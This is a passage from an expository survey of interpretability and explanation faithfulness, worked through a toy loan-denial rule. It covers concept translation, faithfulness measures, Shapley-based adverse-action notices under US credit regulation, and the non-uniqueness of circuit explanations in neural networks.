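*Foundations of Interpretable Models* therefore restricts the translation. It defines a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects, where the objects are exactly those that satisfy all the sentences and the sentences are exactly those that are true of all the objects. If the only sentences are the four factors, "high debt" and the eight profiles with high debt form a concept. A translation is sound if it preserves this match between sentences and objects. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" (one) is not, because not every red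 object is a one. The swap is unsound because it describes an applicant whose only factor is missed payments as one whose only factor is a short history.

The swap may also be only verbal. Suppose the user has learned the two phrases the wrong way round and says "short history" when they mean missed payments. The translation is then sound, and the user has the right rule in mind. This user and the earlier one both agree with the model on all 16 decisions, so testing them on decisions can't tell them apart. To distinguish them, someone would have to show them applicants' files and ask which applicants have a short history.

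Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, had already described a similar test as a transfer of names. The user turns a knob that controls one of their own concepts, watches the model's variables, and gives that concept's name to the variable that moves. For this to work, the variable must change only when its own concept does, and must move in a consistent direction, on average, as that concept increases. A variable that stored the length of a credit history as a scrambled code would keep all the information, but no user could anticipate its values.

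A correctly named variable may still carry other information. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a network learns to record a figure's shape and size, and a classifier can use these two variables to guess its position better than chance. The researchers prove that variables meeting their conditions do not leak information this way.

Soundness also doesn't always determine a single translation. If short histories and missed payments always occurred together among the applicants considered, swapping the two in the translation would leave every set of objects unchanged. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* acknowledges that identifying the right translation in such cases requires more information. For the loan rule, an applicant with only one of the two would provide it.

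### The verification theorem

Let *D* be the number of input features and *K* the number of concepts. According to the theorem in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, a user can verify inference equivariance in fewer than exp(*D*) steps if and only if three conditions hold:

- There are fewer concepts than features (*K* < *D*).
- The concepts form a lossless latent space, and the decision is conditionally interpretable given them.
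- The translation is sound for every concept and for the decision.

If the conditions hold, the user can ignore the original features and take each concept at face value, which leaves at most 2ᴷ combinations to check. Conversely, according to the proof, the table is at least as large as before without enough compression, and the user can't interpret even single variables without a sound translation.

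The theorem assumes that the translation is sound, which is the hardest part to establish. Its step count includes the steps from the concepts to the decision, but not those needed to check the translation. For the loan rule, the single concept "has a complete pair" keeps all the relevant information and leaves only two cases to check. But to find out whether the user's idea of a complete pair covers the same applicants as the model's, someone would have to go through the profiles again.

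The count of 2ᴷ also applies only to yes/no concepts, although the theorem allows concepts with more values. For example, a single variable that numbered the profiles from 0 to 15 would have *K* = 1 and lose no information, but its table would still have 16 rows.

Knowing something about the model's structure can also reduce the number of decisions a user has to check. A user who knows that an extra factor never turns a denial into an approval needs to check only six. If the model denies applicants with only A and B or only C and D, and approves those with exactly one factor from each pair, the user can infer the other ten decisions.

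### Four symmetries

In the position paper *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) say that being able to predict a model's output is essential but "not enough". They define interpretable models by four symmetries, which are transformations that preserve some structure.

| Symmetry | What it requires | What it rules out |
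|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | Some mental model available to the user gives the same results as the model, after translation | Models whose results the user has no way to reproduce |
| Information invariance | A much smaller representation keeps everything in the input that is relevant to the decision | Attribution methods that score the original features, such as LIME and SHAP |
| Concept-closure invariance | Each term covers the same objects for the model and the user | Decision trees and additive models that work on individual pixels |
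| Structural invariance | The model belongs to a class that the user can reason about | Models that compute their decision from concepts with an unrestricted neural network |

The objection to attribution methods is that they leave the user with as many features as before, so verification remains intractable. This hardly matters for the loan rule, whose 16 profiles are easy to check.

Structural invariance matters even for a model this small. Suppose a loan officer can think only in scorecards. No scorecard matches the loan rule on more than 15 profiles, so the rule is not fully interpretable to this officer, however long they study it. Barbiero and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model gives one answer when exactly one of two inputs is on and another answer otherwise. A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot reproduce this pattern, but a researcher can by adding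 a correction for the case where both inputs are on.

The required structure can also depend on the field. In medicine, a risk score may have to rise whenever a risk factor gets worse. Barbiero and colleagues would then exclude an unrestricted neural network, however accurate it is.

The 2025 definition of inference equivariance compares the model with what the user actually infers, while the 2026 version only requires that a matching mental model exist among those the user could form. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that a user can predict the results of any model that fits the user's class of mental models. But the recipient from the first section considers all three pairings possible, including the right one, and still predicts only 14 of 16 profiles. That recipient needs an explanation, or some of the model's past decisions, to find out which pairing is right.

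Structural invariance also probably doesn't constrain how a model computes its output. In the example with the researcher, the model's formula multiplies the two inputs, while the researcher's takes a maximum. Barbiero and colleagues treat them as the same model because they give the same values for all four combinations of inputs. By that standard, the pair program and the either-or program for the loan rule are also the same model, unless their intermediate values count as concepts that the user must also match.

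This also weakens their claim that faithfulness follows from concept closure. They argue that unsound terms would allow conflicting interpretations of the same behaviour. Sound terms may prevent that, but they can't make a statement true. "The program looks for a complete pair" uses every term correctly but is false of the either-or program.

### Agreement and understanding

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* grants that every function is interpretable in principle, because some translation and some user will always satisfy the equation. Without the soundness requirement, the translation alone can satisfy it for almost any user. Suppose the translation describes everyone the model denies as having all four factors, and everyone else as having none. A user who believes that a single factor leads to a denial would then agree with the model on all 16 profiles, but only because the translation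 already computes the decisions, much as an unrestricted alignment map can compute an algorithm itself.

Soundness rules out this translation, but it doesn't limit how the user reaches the answer. A user can satisfy the equation by looking up each decision in a printed list of all 16, or by spending years working through a network's calculations by hand. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* defines the term as the degree to which a person can "consistently predict the model's result", an idea it takes from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo. *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, which claims to include their definition, reports it as predicting results correctly and efficiently. The equation requires only correctness. Structural invariance helps somewhat, because a class of models that a person can reason about presumably excludes those that require years of arithmetic.

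In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) adopts the other informal definition from Biran and Cotton: interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. He separates questions about what happened from questions about how and why it happened, which require people to imagine changes to the situation. The user who expects denial at three or more factors correctly predicts a denial for an applicant with A, B and C. But this user would wrongly attribute the denial to the applicant having three factors, and wrongly expect that clearing the missed payments would secure the loan, because A and B are sufficient for denial on their own.

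A test on that one applicant would miss the error, but a test on all 16 profiles would reveal it, because the user also expects an approval for an applicant with only A and B. A user who agrees with the model on every profile can therefore correctly answer every question about changing the factors. To that extent, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* is justified in claiming to include the causal definition.

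This agreement does not extend to causes inside the program. Suppose one program checks A and B first and stops as soon as it finds a complete pair, while another starts with C and D. For the applicant with all four factors, the first program never checks missed payments and the second never checks high debt. Both programs make the same 16 decisions, so a user can agree completely with both without knowing which factors led to this denial.

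*Foundations of Interpretable Models* offers a partial answer, functional transparency, which also requires users' inferences to agree with the model's results after users change its parameters. Someone who thinks the bank's program checks for complete pairs would correctly predict what happens when the bank deletes a check from the pair program, but not from the either-or program. This addition moves the definition towards the mechanistic view, and the user has to check possible changes to the model as well as possible inputs.

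All of this assumes that someone can find out what *h* is. Barbiero and colleagues take the properties of the user's mental models as given. Marconato and colleagues say it isn't clear in advance which transformations a person can follow, because this depends on the person's knowledge and cognitive limits. They leave the question to user studies. Such a study is essentially the prediction test without an explanation, and it records only the user's answers, which depend on both *h* and the translation. If a user wrongly expects a denial for high debt with missed payments, they may have the wrong pairing in mind or have misunderstood "missed payments".

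Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking the user to sort files by each factor before asking for any decisions. For the loan rule, that would take 64 judgements about factors and 16 about decisions. People may also answer the same question differently on different days. The 2026 version allows a mental model to give probabilities, so it can represent this variation, but researchers would have to repeat each question to estimate those probabilities. For a model of realistic size, they could test only a sample of inputs and would have to assume that the user reasons the same way about the rest.

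## Whether one measure of faithfulness can be the right one

For the loan applicant with all four factors, the rationale "A and B" scores better than "A and C" on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. Both results are exact, because anyone can work out the decisions by hand.

Shanklin and colleagues call two measures rank-non-equivalent if they can put the same two explanations in opposite orders. For measures *F* and *F′*, there must be a model score *s*, an input *x* and two explanations *e* and *e′* of the model's output for *x* such that

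*F* ranks *e* above *e′*, and *F′* ranks *e′* above *e*

The score *s* is higher when the model supports its decision more strongly. A tie under either measure doesn't count as a reversal. But one reversal is enough to meet the definition, so the definition doesn't show how often two measures disagree in practice.

Reversals don't depend on the loan rule's unusual feature of having two separate grounds for denial. In an example from the same paper, a model with four features gives an input a score of 20. Removing the first feature alone lowers the score by 12, and removing the second, third or fourth alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The table compares three attributions. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each attribution's rationale is the two features it scores highest. Infidelity, the squared gap between predicted and actual changes, is calculated here only for the removal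 of single features.

| Scores for the four features | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different attribution highest. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but the model scores only 1 when it is given just that attribution's top two features. The model isn't erratic, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

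### Three choices in every measure

To find out where such measures differ, Shanklin and colleagues write them all in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(*e*; *x*, *s*) = 𝒜 over ω drawn from ν of ℓ(ω; *s*)

The distribution ν determines which other inputs the evaluator compares with *x*. The rule ℓ scores the model's response to each comparison ω, and higher scores favour the explanation. The aggregation 𝒜 combines these scores into one number. A specification is a particular choice of ν, ℓ and 𝒜.

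Four conditions keep the parts separate. The evaluator may not use the model's scores to select the comparisons. The assessment may use the model only through its scores for the original input and the comparison input. The aggregation may depend only on the distribution of assessments, and if these are single numbers, raising one must never lower the total. Finally, the explanation must affect either the comparisons or the assessments. A specification reconstructs a published measure if it gives the same values up to a positive rescaling and a shift, so the ranking is also the same.

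Comprehensiveness is a simple case. For the rationale "A and C", the only comparison is the applicant without A and C. The assessment is the drop in the score, 1 − 0 = 1, and the aggregation is the mean of this single number.

Faithfulness correlation differs in all three parts. The evaluator repeatedly picks a random set *S* of *n* features and replaces their values with reference values. Each assessment pairs the drop in the model's score with the sum of the attribution's scores for the features in *S*. The aggregation is the correlation between the two, so an attribution does well if larger sums go with larger drops.

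This measure cannot rank any two attributions for the applicant with all four factors. Suppose *n* is 2 and the attribution's four scores add up to *T*. Removing A and B, or C and D, does not change the decision, and the sums for these two pairs average *T*/2. Removing any of the other four pairs reverses the denial, and the sums for those pairs also average *T*/2. The correlation is therefore undefined if all six sums are equal, as they are for Shapley values, and zero otherwise. If *n* is 1 or 3, every removal has the same effect, so the correlation is always undefined.

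Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight measures in this way and sort them into three families. Faithfulness correlation is the only one of the eight that doesn't aggregate by taking the mean.

| Family | Measure | Inputs compared with the original | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | perturbed inputs | the attribution predicts the change in score |
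| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | larger sums go with larger drops |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | the score falls |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | top-ranked features replaced step by step | the score falls early |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | top-ranked features perturbed | the score changes in either direction |
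| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | the score stays high |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | the score recovers early |
| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | all other features perturbed | the score stays the same |

The common form shows that some of these measures are closely related. The area over the perturbation curve scores each comparison the same way as comprehensiveness, but averages over rationales of several lengths. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are even more closely related when they remove features in the same way, because the comprehensiveness of a rationale then equals the sufficiency score of the features it leaves out. For example, "A and C" scores well on comprehensiveness because B and D alone are not enough for a denial.

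### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues consider three diagnoses of the disagreement, which call for different responses.

The measures could reflect rival concepts of faithfulness, which would differ on the kinds of facts about a model that an explanation has to match. Similarly, people who disagree about fairness often have different ideas of what fairness is, and no choice of formula will reconcile them.

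Alternatively, the measures could all track the same quantity imperfectly, like several thermometers in one room. Researchers would then check whether the measures agree and try to reduce their errors. Some have approached faithfulness this way. Shanklin and colleagues cite a study that applied reliability tests from psychometrics to measures for image explanations and found that the measures don't all track the same thing.

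Shanklin and colleagues favour the view that faithfulness is a single requirement with parts left open, which each measure fills in differently. All eight measures assess an explanation using the model's scores for the original input and the comparison inputs. They differ in the claim attributed to the explanation, the inputs that claim covers and how the results are combined. The measures do not approximate a common target, because each reconstruction reproduces its measure exactly.

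Another argument, which doesn't depend on the reconstructions, is that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and a rationale doesn't make one until its meaning is specified. The rationale "A and B" could mean that these factors are enough for a denial, which is true of the loan applicant, or that the denial depends on them, which is false. An attribution is just as ambiguous. It could be read as predicting changes in the score, ranking the features or only identifying the top few.

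The loan rule supports this argument. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give conflicting results even with all 16 decisions available, when there is no measurement error. Spelling out the two claims removes the conflict, because "A and B are enough" and "the denial depends on having A or C" are both true. In the terms of the logical definitions, {A, B} is a sufficient reason and {A, C} is a necessary one.

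The case against rival concepts of faithfulness is weaker, because the functional admits only measures that use the model's scores, and these all judge accuracy by the model's behaviour. The pair program and the either-or program have the same scores on every profile, so no specification of the functional could show that "the program looks for a complete pair" is true of one and false of the other. Defenders of the mechanistic view would call this a disagreement about what faithfulness is. Shanklin and colleagues restrict their conclusion to attributions and rationales and exclude procedures such as ROAR that retrain the model. Their diagnosis is convincing within those limits, but it doesn't settle the dispute between the behavioural and mechanistic views.

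They also report that in 2021 Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement "vague and incomplete" and suggested filling in the open parts by requiring an explanation to be faithful to the causal story that people read into it. For the rationale "A and B", an evaluator would first have to find out whether applicants take it to mean "these were enough" or "without these you would have got the loan". If applicants understand it differently, the same letter could be faithful for one and unfaithful for another.

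### Stating the problem before judging the method

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object that researchers often design an algorithm first and then look for uses for it. The algorithm's output has no agreed meaning, so the algorithm becomes the definition of what it is supposed to find. They give LIME as an example, because the paper that introduced it never defined which features would be correct to highlight.

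They propose that researchers start with what users and other stakeholders need to know. Researchers would then turn these needs into formal problems, design methods to solve them, analyse the methods mathematically and test them on artificial data with known correct explanations. They would improve secondary properties such as robustness only after that.

Their main evidence concerns suppressor variables, features that improve a model's predictions even though they are statistically unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may use age to identify whether a patient's reading is unusually high.

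In a simple example, a target *Y* is unrelated to a feature *X*₂, and a second feature is *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂. The best model is *X*₁ + *X*₂, which recovers *Y* exactly. If *Y* is 1 and *X*₂ is 3, then *X*₁ is −2 and the model outputs 1. Setting *X*₂ to zero changes the output to −2. Tests that remove features therefore reward an attribution for giving *X*₂ a high score, even though *X*₂ alone reveals nothing about *Y*. Haufe and colleagues report that Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and several other methods give non-zero scores to features like *X*₂, called suppressors, although for Shapley values this may depend on how the method treats missing features.

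For many purposes they consider this a failure. They define a statistical association property, which holds if only features statistically associated with the target receive non-zero scores. A doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that older patients are more likely to have the disease. A regulator who sees that a hiring model gives weight to sex cannot tell whether the model favours one sex or uses this information to correct another feature for a difference between the sexes.

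But the high score for *X*₂ is accurate about the model, because the model's formula contains *X*₂ and changing that input alone changes the output. The mistake is to draw a conclusion from the score about the target, which is part of the outside world. The example therefore shows that faithfulness is not enough for some purposes, as Haufe and colleagues themselves say, but it doesn't show that tests based on removal measure faithfulness wrongly.

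In the same example, if *X*₂ rose from 3 to 5 in reality, *X*₁ would fall from −2 to −4 and the output would still be 1. An evaluator who changes *X*₂ alone finds a large effect, while one who lets *X*₁ respond finds none. Choosing between these comparisons requires knowing how the features affect each other, and the model's formula doesn't contain that information.

Formalising a problem can also show that the available information is not enough to solve it. Haufe and colleagues cite work that defined algorithmic recourse as finding the smallest set of actions that would change a model's output. This definition allowed researchers to prove that the task generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal relations among the inputs, which observational data alone can't provide. Applicants who only get a list of features to change would not learn of this problem from the list. After the proof,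 researchers could look for methods that work with partial causal knowledge.

Haufe and colleagues don't expect a single correct measure either. They argue that no single explanation can answer the different questions that regulators, doctors and developers have. Shanklin and colleagues treat existing measures as candidates, one of which may be right for a particular setting, but Haufe and colleagues think that common measures of faithfulness fail for most of the purposes people have in mind. Their own proposal also relies on judgement, since nobody can formally prove, as they acknowledge, that a formal problem matches what the stakeholders wanted. They recommend seeking consensus among people from different disciplines.

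### Whether a stated decision settles the choice

A stricter position is that a measure can be right only for a stated decision. Guo and colleagues' measure, the improvement in a decision-maker's expected payoff, already requires one. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. If the applicant acts on a listed feature, the model's output should change, so false positives are harmful. The scientist can weed out false positives but may never notice a promising feature the explanation omits. The scientist may also accept a much longer explanation.

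The reversal on the loan rule is easy to resolve once there is a decision to make. Comprehensiveness suits an applicant who can fix two factors and wants to know which ones to choose. The applicant should prefer "A and C", because fixing these would secure the loan, while fixing A and B would not. Sufficiency suits an auditor who learns that the record of missed payments may be wrong and has to decide whether to reopen the case. The auditor should prefer "A and B", because it shows that the loan would be denied whether or not the payments were missed.

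However, a false explanation can lead to a good decision, just as it can improve predictions. If the bank wrongly tells the applicant that the pairs are AC and BD, the applicant may choose to fix A and D. This also breaks up the true pairs, so the applicant gets the loan. A measure based only on that outcome would give the false explanation a perfect score. The decision can help determine which claim an explanation should make, but the evaluator still has to check whether the claim is true. This approach is also hard to apply to an explanation with several purposes, such as the notice that US lenders send to people they turn down.

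### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The regulation's official interpretation requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit score may name only factors that it scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

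These requirements remain in force, although US policy on fair lending has changed. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. It then amended Regulation B with a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress. The rule's three main changes, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, are that it removes the "effects test" for discrimination, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule left the notification requirements in place.

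In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the US bank Wells Fargo propose a way to select the reasons for a rejection. They compare the rejected applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. They use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' predicted log-odds of default among the factors, and report the factors with the largest values as the reasons. The log-odds of default are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment.

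They also recommend treating closely correlated features as one factor. In their example with simulated credit card data, the model gives one rejected applicant a 29.4 per cent probability of default and the reference applicant 1.6 per cent. The length of the credit history accounts for about 59 per cent of the difference in log-odds and recent credit inquiries for 36 per cent, so these two become the reasons given for the rejection.

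Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure has a measure of faithfulness built into it. Among notices with the same number of reasons, the procedure picks the one that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. This variant replaces groups of the rejected applicant's factors with reference values and gives the most weight to very small and very large groups. A notice scores well if replacing more of its named factors tends to produce larger drops in the log-odds.

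### The choice of reference applicant

Nair and colleagues' procedure can use any approved applicant as the reference. They discuss building the reference from typical or favourable values of each feature, or using the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan. Their illustration uses the 75th percentile of each feature, which puts the reference applicant well inside the approved region.

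Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference closer to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving them. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The notice is also supposed to help applicants see where they fell short, and comparing them with someone who barely qualified does this better than comparing them with an ideal customer.

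Under the loan rule, the approved applicants nearest to someone with all four factors have exactly one factor from each pair. If the reference applicant has A and C, then B and D get 1/2 each and the other factors get 0. A two-reason notice would list B and D, and fixing them would secure the loan. If the reference applicant has no factors, all four get 1/4. A two-reason notice that breaks the tie arbitrarily might then list A and B, and fixing those two would not secure the loan. The nearer reference is therefore better for this applicant, but four references are equally near, and each produces a different notice. Averaging over all four gives every factor 1/4 again.

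Sudjianto, who was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers, and Burakov found similar problems in a more realistic simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). Their model rejected the riskiest 20 per cent of simulated applicants, and they compared each rejected applicant in their sample with 50 people who had only just passed. They chose these 50 first at random, then by how similar the model treated them as being to the applicant. Switching from random to similar people changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of the rejected applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7 per cent, so the choice of comparison group mattered more than the model's errors.

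One rejected applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 per cent of their available credit. Compared with the random group, overdue payments added 1.87 to the log-odds and credit use subtracted 0.07, because the group's average credit use was also 53 per cent. Everyone in the similar group had overdue payments, but their average credit use was only 27 per cent. Compared with them, credit use added 1.14 and overdue payments 0.61, so credit use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was large. Both groups were close to the passing score, so either is an acceptable comparison under the legal example and the argument from Shanklin and colleagues.

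### Factors that count only together

The treatment of interactions is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Overdue payments raise the log-odds by 3 and recent inquiries by 2.5, independently of everything else. The Shapley calculation divides the joint effect equally, giving the two interacting factors 2 each. A notice that lists only the two largest contributions therefore gives overdue payments and recent inquiries as the reasons.

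But correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice would. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Calculating the effects of whole notices shows how this case relates to the reversal on the loan rule.

| Reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Increase in log-odds from these factors alone | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects them |
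|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history and high utilisation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| High utilisation and overdue payments | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The Shapley notice also scores best on sufficiency, but the notice that names high utilisation and overdue payments scores better on comprehensiveness. If the applicant needed the log-odds to fall by 6 to get the loan, acting on the other notice would be enough, but acting on the Shapley notice would not.

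The regulation doesn't settle which notice is right. Nair and colleagues divide joint effects so that the factors' contributions add up to the total difference. This is reasonable if a principal reason must account for a large share of that difference. But the lender doesn't have to report shares, and one purpose of the notice is to help people correct errors and improve their applications. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender would have to explain why dividing the difference should determine which reasons the applicant sees.

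They don't propose ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, because this fails when either of two factors is enough for a penalty. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither factor any credit. It also fails for the loan applicant with all four factors, since no single correction changes the decision.

Ranking notices by the effect of correcting all their factors together would solve that problem and select a notice such as "A and C". But that notice would leave out B and D, which count against this applicant exactly as much as A and C do. If A and C are principal reasons, so are B and D, and the lender may not omit them. A notice that listed all four would meet this requirement and get perfect scores on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but it would not show the applicant which two to fix.

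## When two interpretations count as the same

One form of the loan rule requires both factors in at least one pair, and the other requires four either-or conditions to be met. These could be two interpretations of a model or one interpretation worded in two ways, depending on what must match for interpretations to count as the same.

An applicant or an auditor can usually treat two interpretations as the same if they give the same decisions on all inputs. The two forms are the same by this standard, because the programs that follow them compute the same decision function.

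For an engineer who plans to change the program, two interpretations count as the same only if they predict the same responses to interventions. By this standard the two forms differ, because deleting a check affects the two programs differently.

For a researcher who wants to apply an interpretation of one network to others, two interpretations count as the same only if they have the same set of possible implementations. Agreement on a single network is not enough. "Look for a complete pair" and "go straight from the profile to the decision" fail this test because the either-or program goes from the profile to the decision without looking for a pair, so it implements only the second.

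When explanations are written for a known audience, it may be enough to count two as the same if they produce the same beliefs in that audience. A reader who knows that the factors form two pairs can infer the whole rule from either "high debt and a short credit history are enough for a denial" or "missed payments and many recent applications are enough." A reader who didn't know about the pairs would learn different things from the two statements.

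Identical explanations don't guarantee identical models either. The three possible pairings are three decision functions with one set of Shapley values.

### How many interpretations one network allows

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests for mechanistic explanations single out one explanation. They call this property identifiability, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. They count two explanations as incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but differ in the algorithm they describe or in where they locate it in the network.

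They used networks small enough to list every candidate. Their first example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two directions:

- **From the network to the algorithm:** They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that matched the neurons' activations. A circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.
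- **From the algorithm to the network:** They took two formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched each formula's intermediate values under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

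These counts overstate the disagreement in one respect. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. In some of them, one neuron stands for "not both inputs" and another for "neither input". A later neuron that receives these two values could compute "at least one of them is true" or just copy "not both". The two readings give the same result for every input, because "neither" is never true when "not both" is false. They would differ only if someone forced the two neurons into that combination. The 24 interpretations assign only six different sets of true/false values to the neurons across the four possible inputs.

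The remaining six are ambiguous in a different way. A boundary at −0.003 on the first neuron's activation separates the case where both inputs are on from the other cases, so the neuron seems to compute "not both". A boundary at 0.321 separates the case where neither is on, so the same neuron seems to compute "neither". Both readings correctly describe the activations. A variable with three values, for zero, one or two inputs on, would cover both, but the search allowed only true and false.

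Still, this doesn't account for the whole result. The 159 perfect matches passed the interventions, so neither agreement on decisions nor the standard intervention test identifies a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation could not settle the choice in their experiments either, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

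### Does it matter that there are several?

Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation may not need to be unique, since people who want only to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. For people who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter criteria from causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component.

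They also acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for multiple circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers sorted the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token (a word or part of a word) appeared in the training data, and added a control group that mixed frequencies. For each group and model, they ran a standard search three times that removes the connections that matter least and keeps the rest as a circuit.

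The resulting 75 circuits differed in structure from band to band, as if the models handled rare and common tokens separately. But connections found in only one band also improved performance in the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Internal values from one band also worked when the researchers pasted them into runs on another. The researchers call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

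To check that their tests could find a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests detected the difference in the six models where the two rules had first been confirmed to use different components. On the repeated sequences, the tests could have missed accuracy advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points. The tests also didn't examine individual token positions or features inside a component.

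According to this reply, there are many circuits, but they are not rival explanations. If they respond alike to interventions, they differ only in which of several redundant connections the search happened to keep. That may not hold in general, though. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared its own circuits functionally and found that they were not interchangeable. It also addresses explanations that people file as evidence, where choosing between defensible analyses could change what the evidence appears to show.

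*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The number of explanations may therefore depend on the question as well as the model.

### Comparing whole sets of implementations

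If one circuit can have several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits, comparing single examples does little to show whether two interpretations are the same. Sun and Toneva therefore propose that two interpretations are equivalent when every model that implements one also implements the other.

An implementation of an interpretation *A* is any version of the network's computation for which *A* is an η-faithful interpretation under some permitted alignment map. Let *S*(*A*) be the set of all implementations of *A*. Given a distance between individual implementations, Sun and Toneva define the distance between two interpretations as the Hausdorff distance between their sets:

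*d*(*A*₁, *A*₂) = the larger of

- the greatest distance from any member of *S*(*A*₁) to its nearest member of *S*(*A*₂)
- the greatest distance from any member of *S*(*A*₂) to its nearest member of *S*(*A*₁)

The interpretive compression of *A*, written κ(*A*), is the greatest distance between any two members of *S*(*A*). It measures how much the interpretation leaves undetermined about the network.

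Suppose the pair program and the either-or program are the only possible loan programs, and the distance between them is 1. Only the pair program implements "Look for a complete pair", so that interpretation's compression is 0. Both programs implement "Go straight from the profile to the decision", so its compression is 1. The distance between the two interpretations is also 1, because the either-or program is 1 away from the nearest program that looks for a pair. The interpretations are therefore not equivalent, even though the pair program implements both. The same applies to Méloux and colleagues' result, because a network with two interpretations belongs to two sets that may otherwise be very different.

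The definition still depends on the permitted alignment maps and on a fixed level of detail. A single program could run both loan programs side by side and average their decisions. Sun and Toneva prove that any two circuits with the same outputs have a common implementation of this kind. Without restrictions, this standard would reduce to agreement on decisions, as the mechanistic view does.

### Bounds from representations

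Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation for a large network. Sun and Toneva therefore try to relate the distance between interpretations to something researchers can measure, the similarity of two networks' representations, meaning their activations at each layer. The distance *d*ᵣ between two representations is the error that remains after the best linear map that does not magnify its input, taken in whichever direction leaves the larger error.

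They prove an upper and a lower bound:

*d*(*A*₁, *A*₂) ≤ κ(*A*₁) + κ(*A*₂) + *d*ᵣ + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ + 2ω

*d*(*A*₁, *A*₂) ≥ ( *d*ᵣ − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ ) / ( *L* + 1 )

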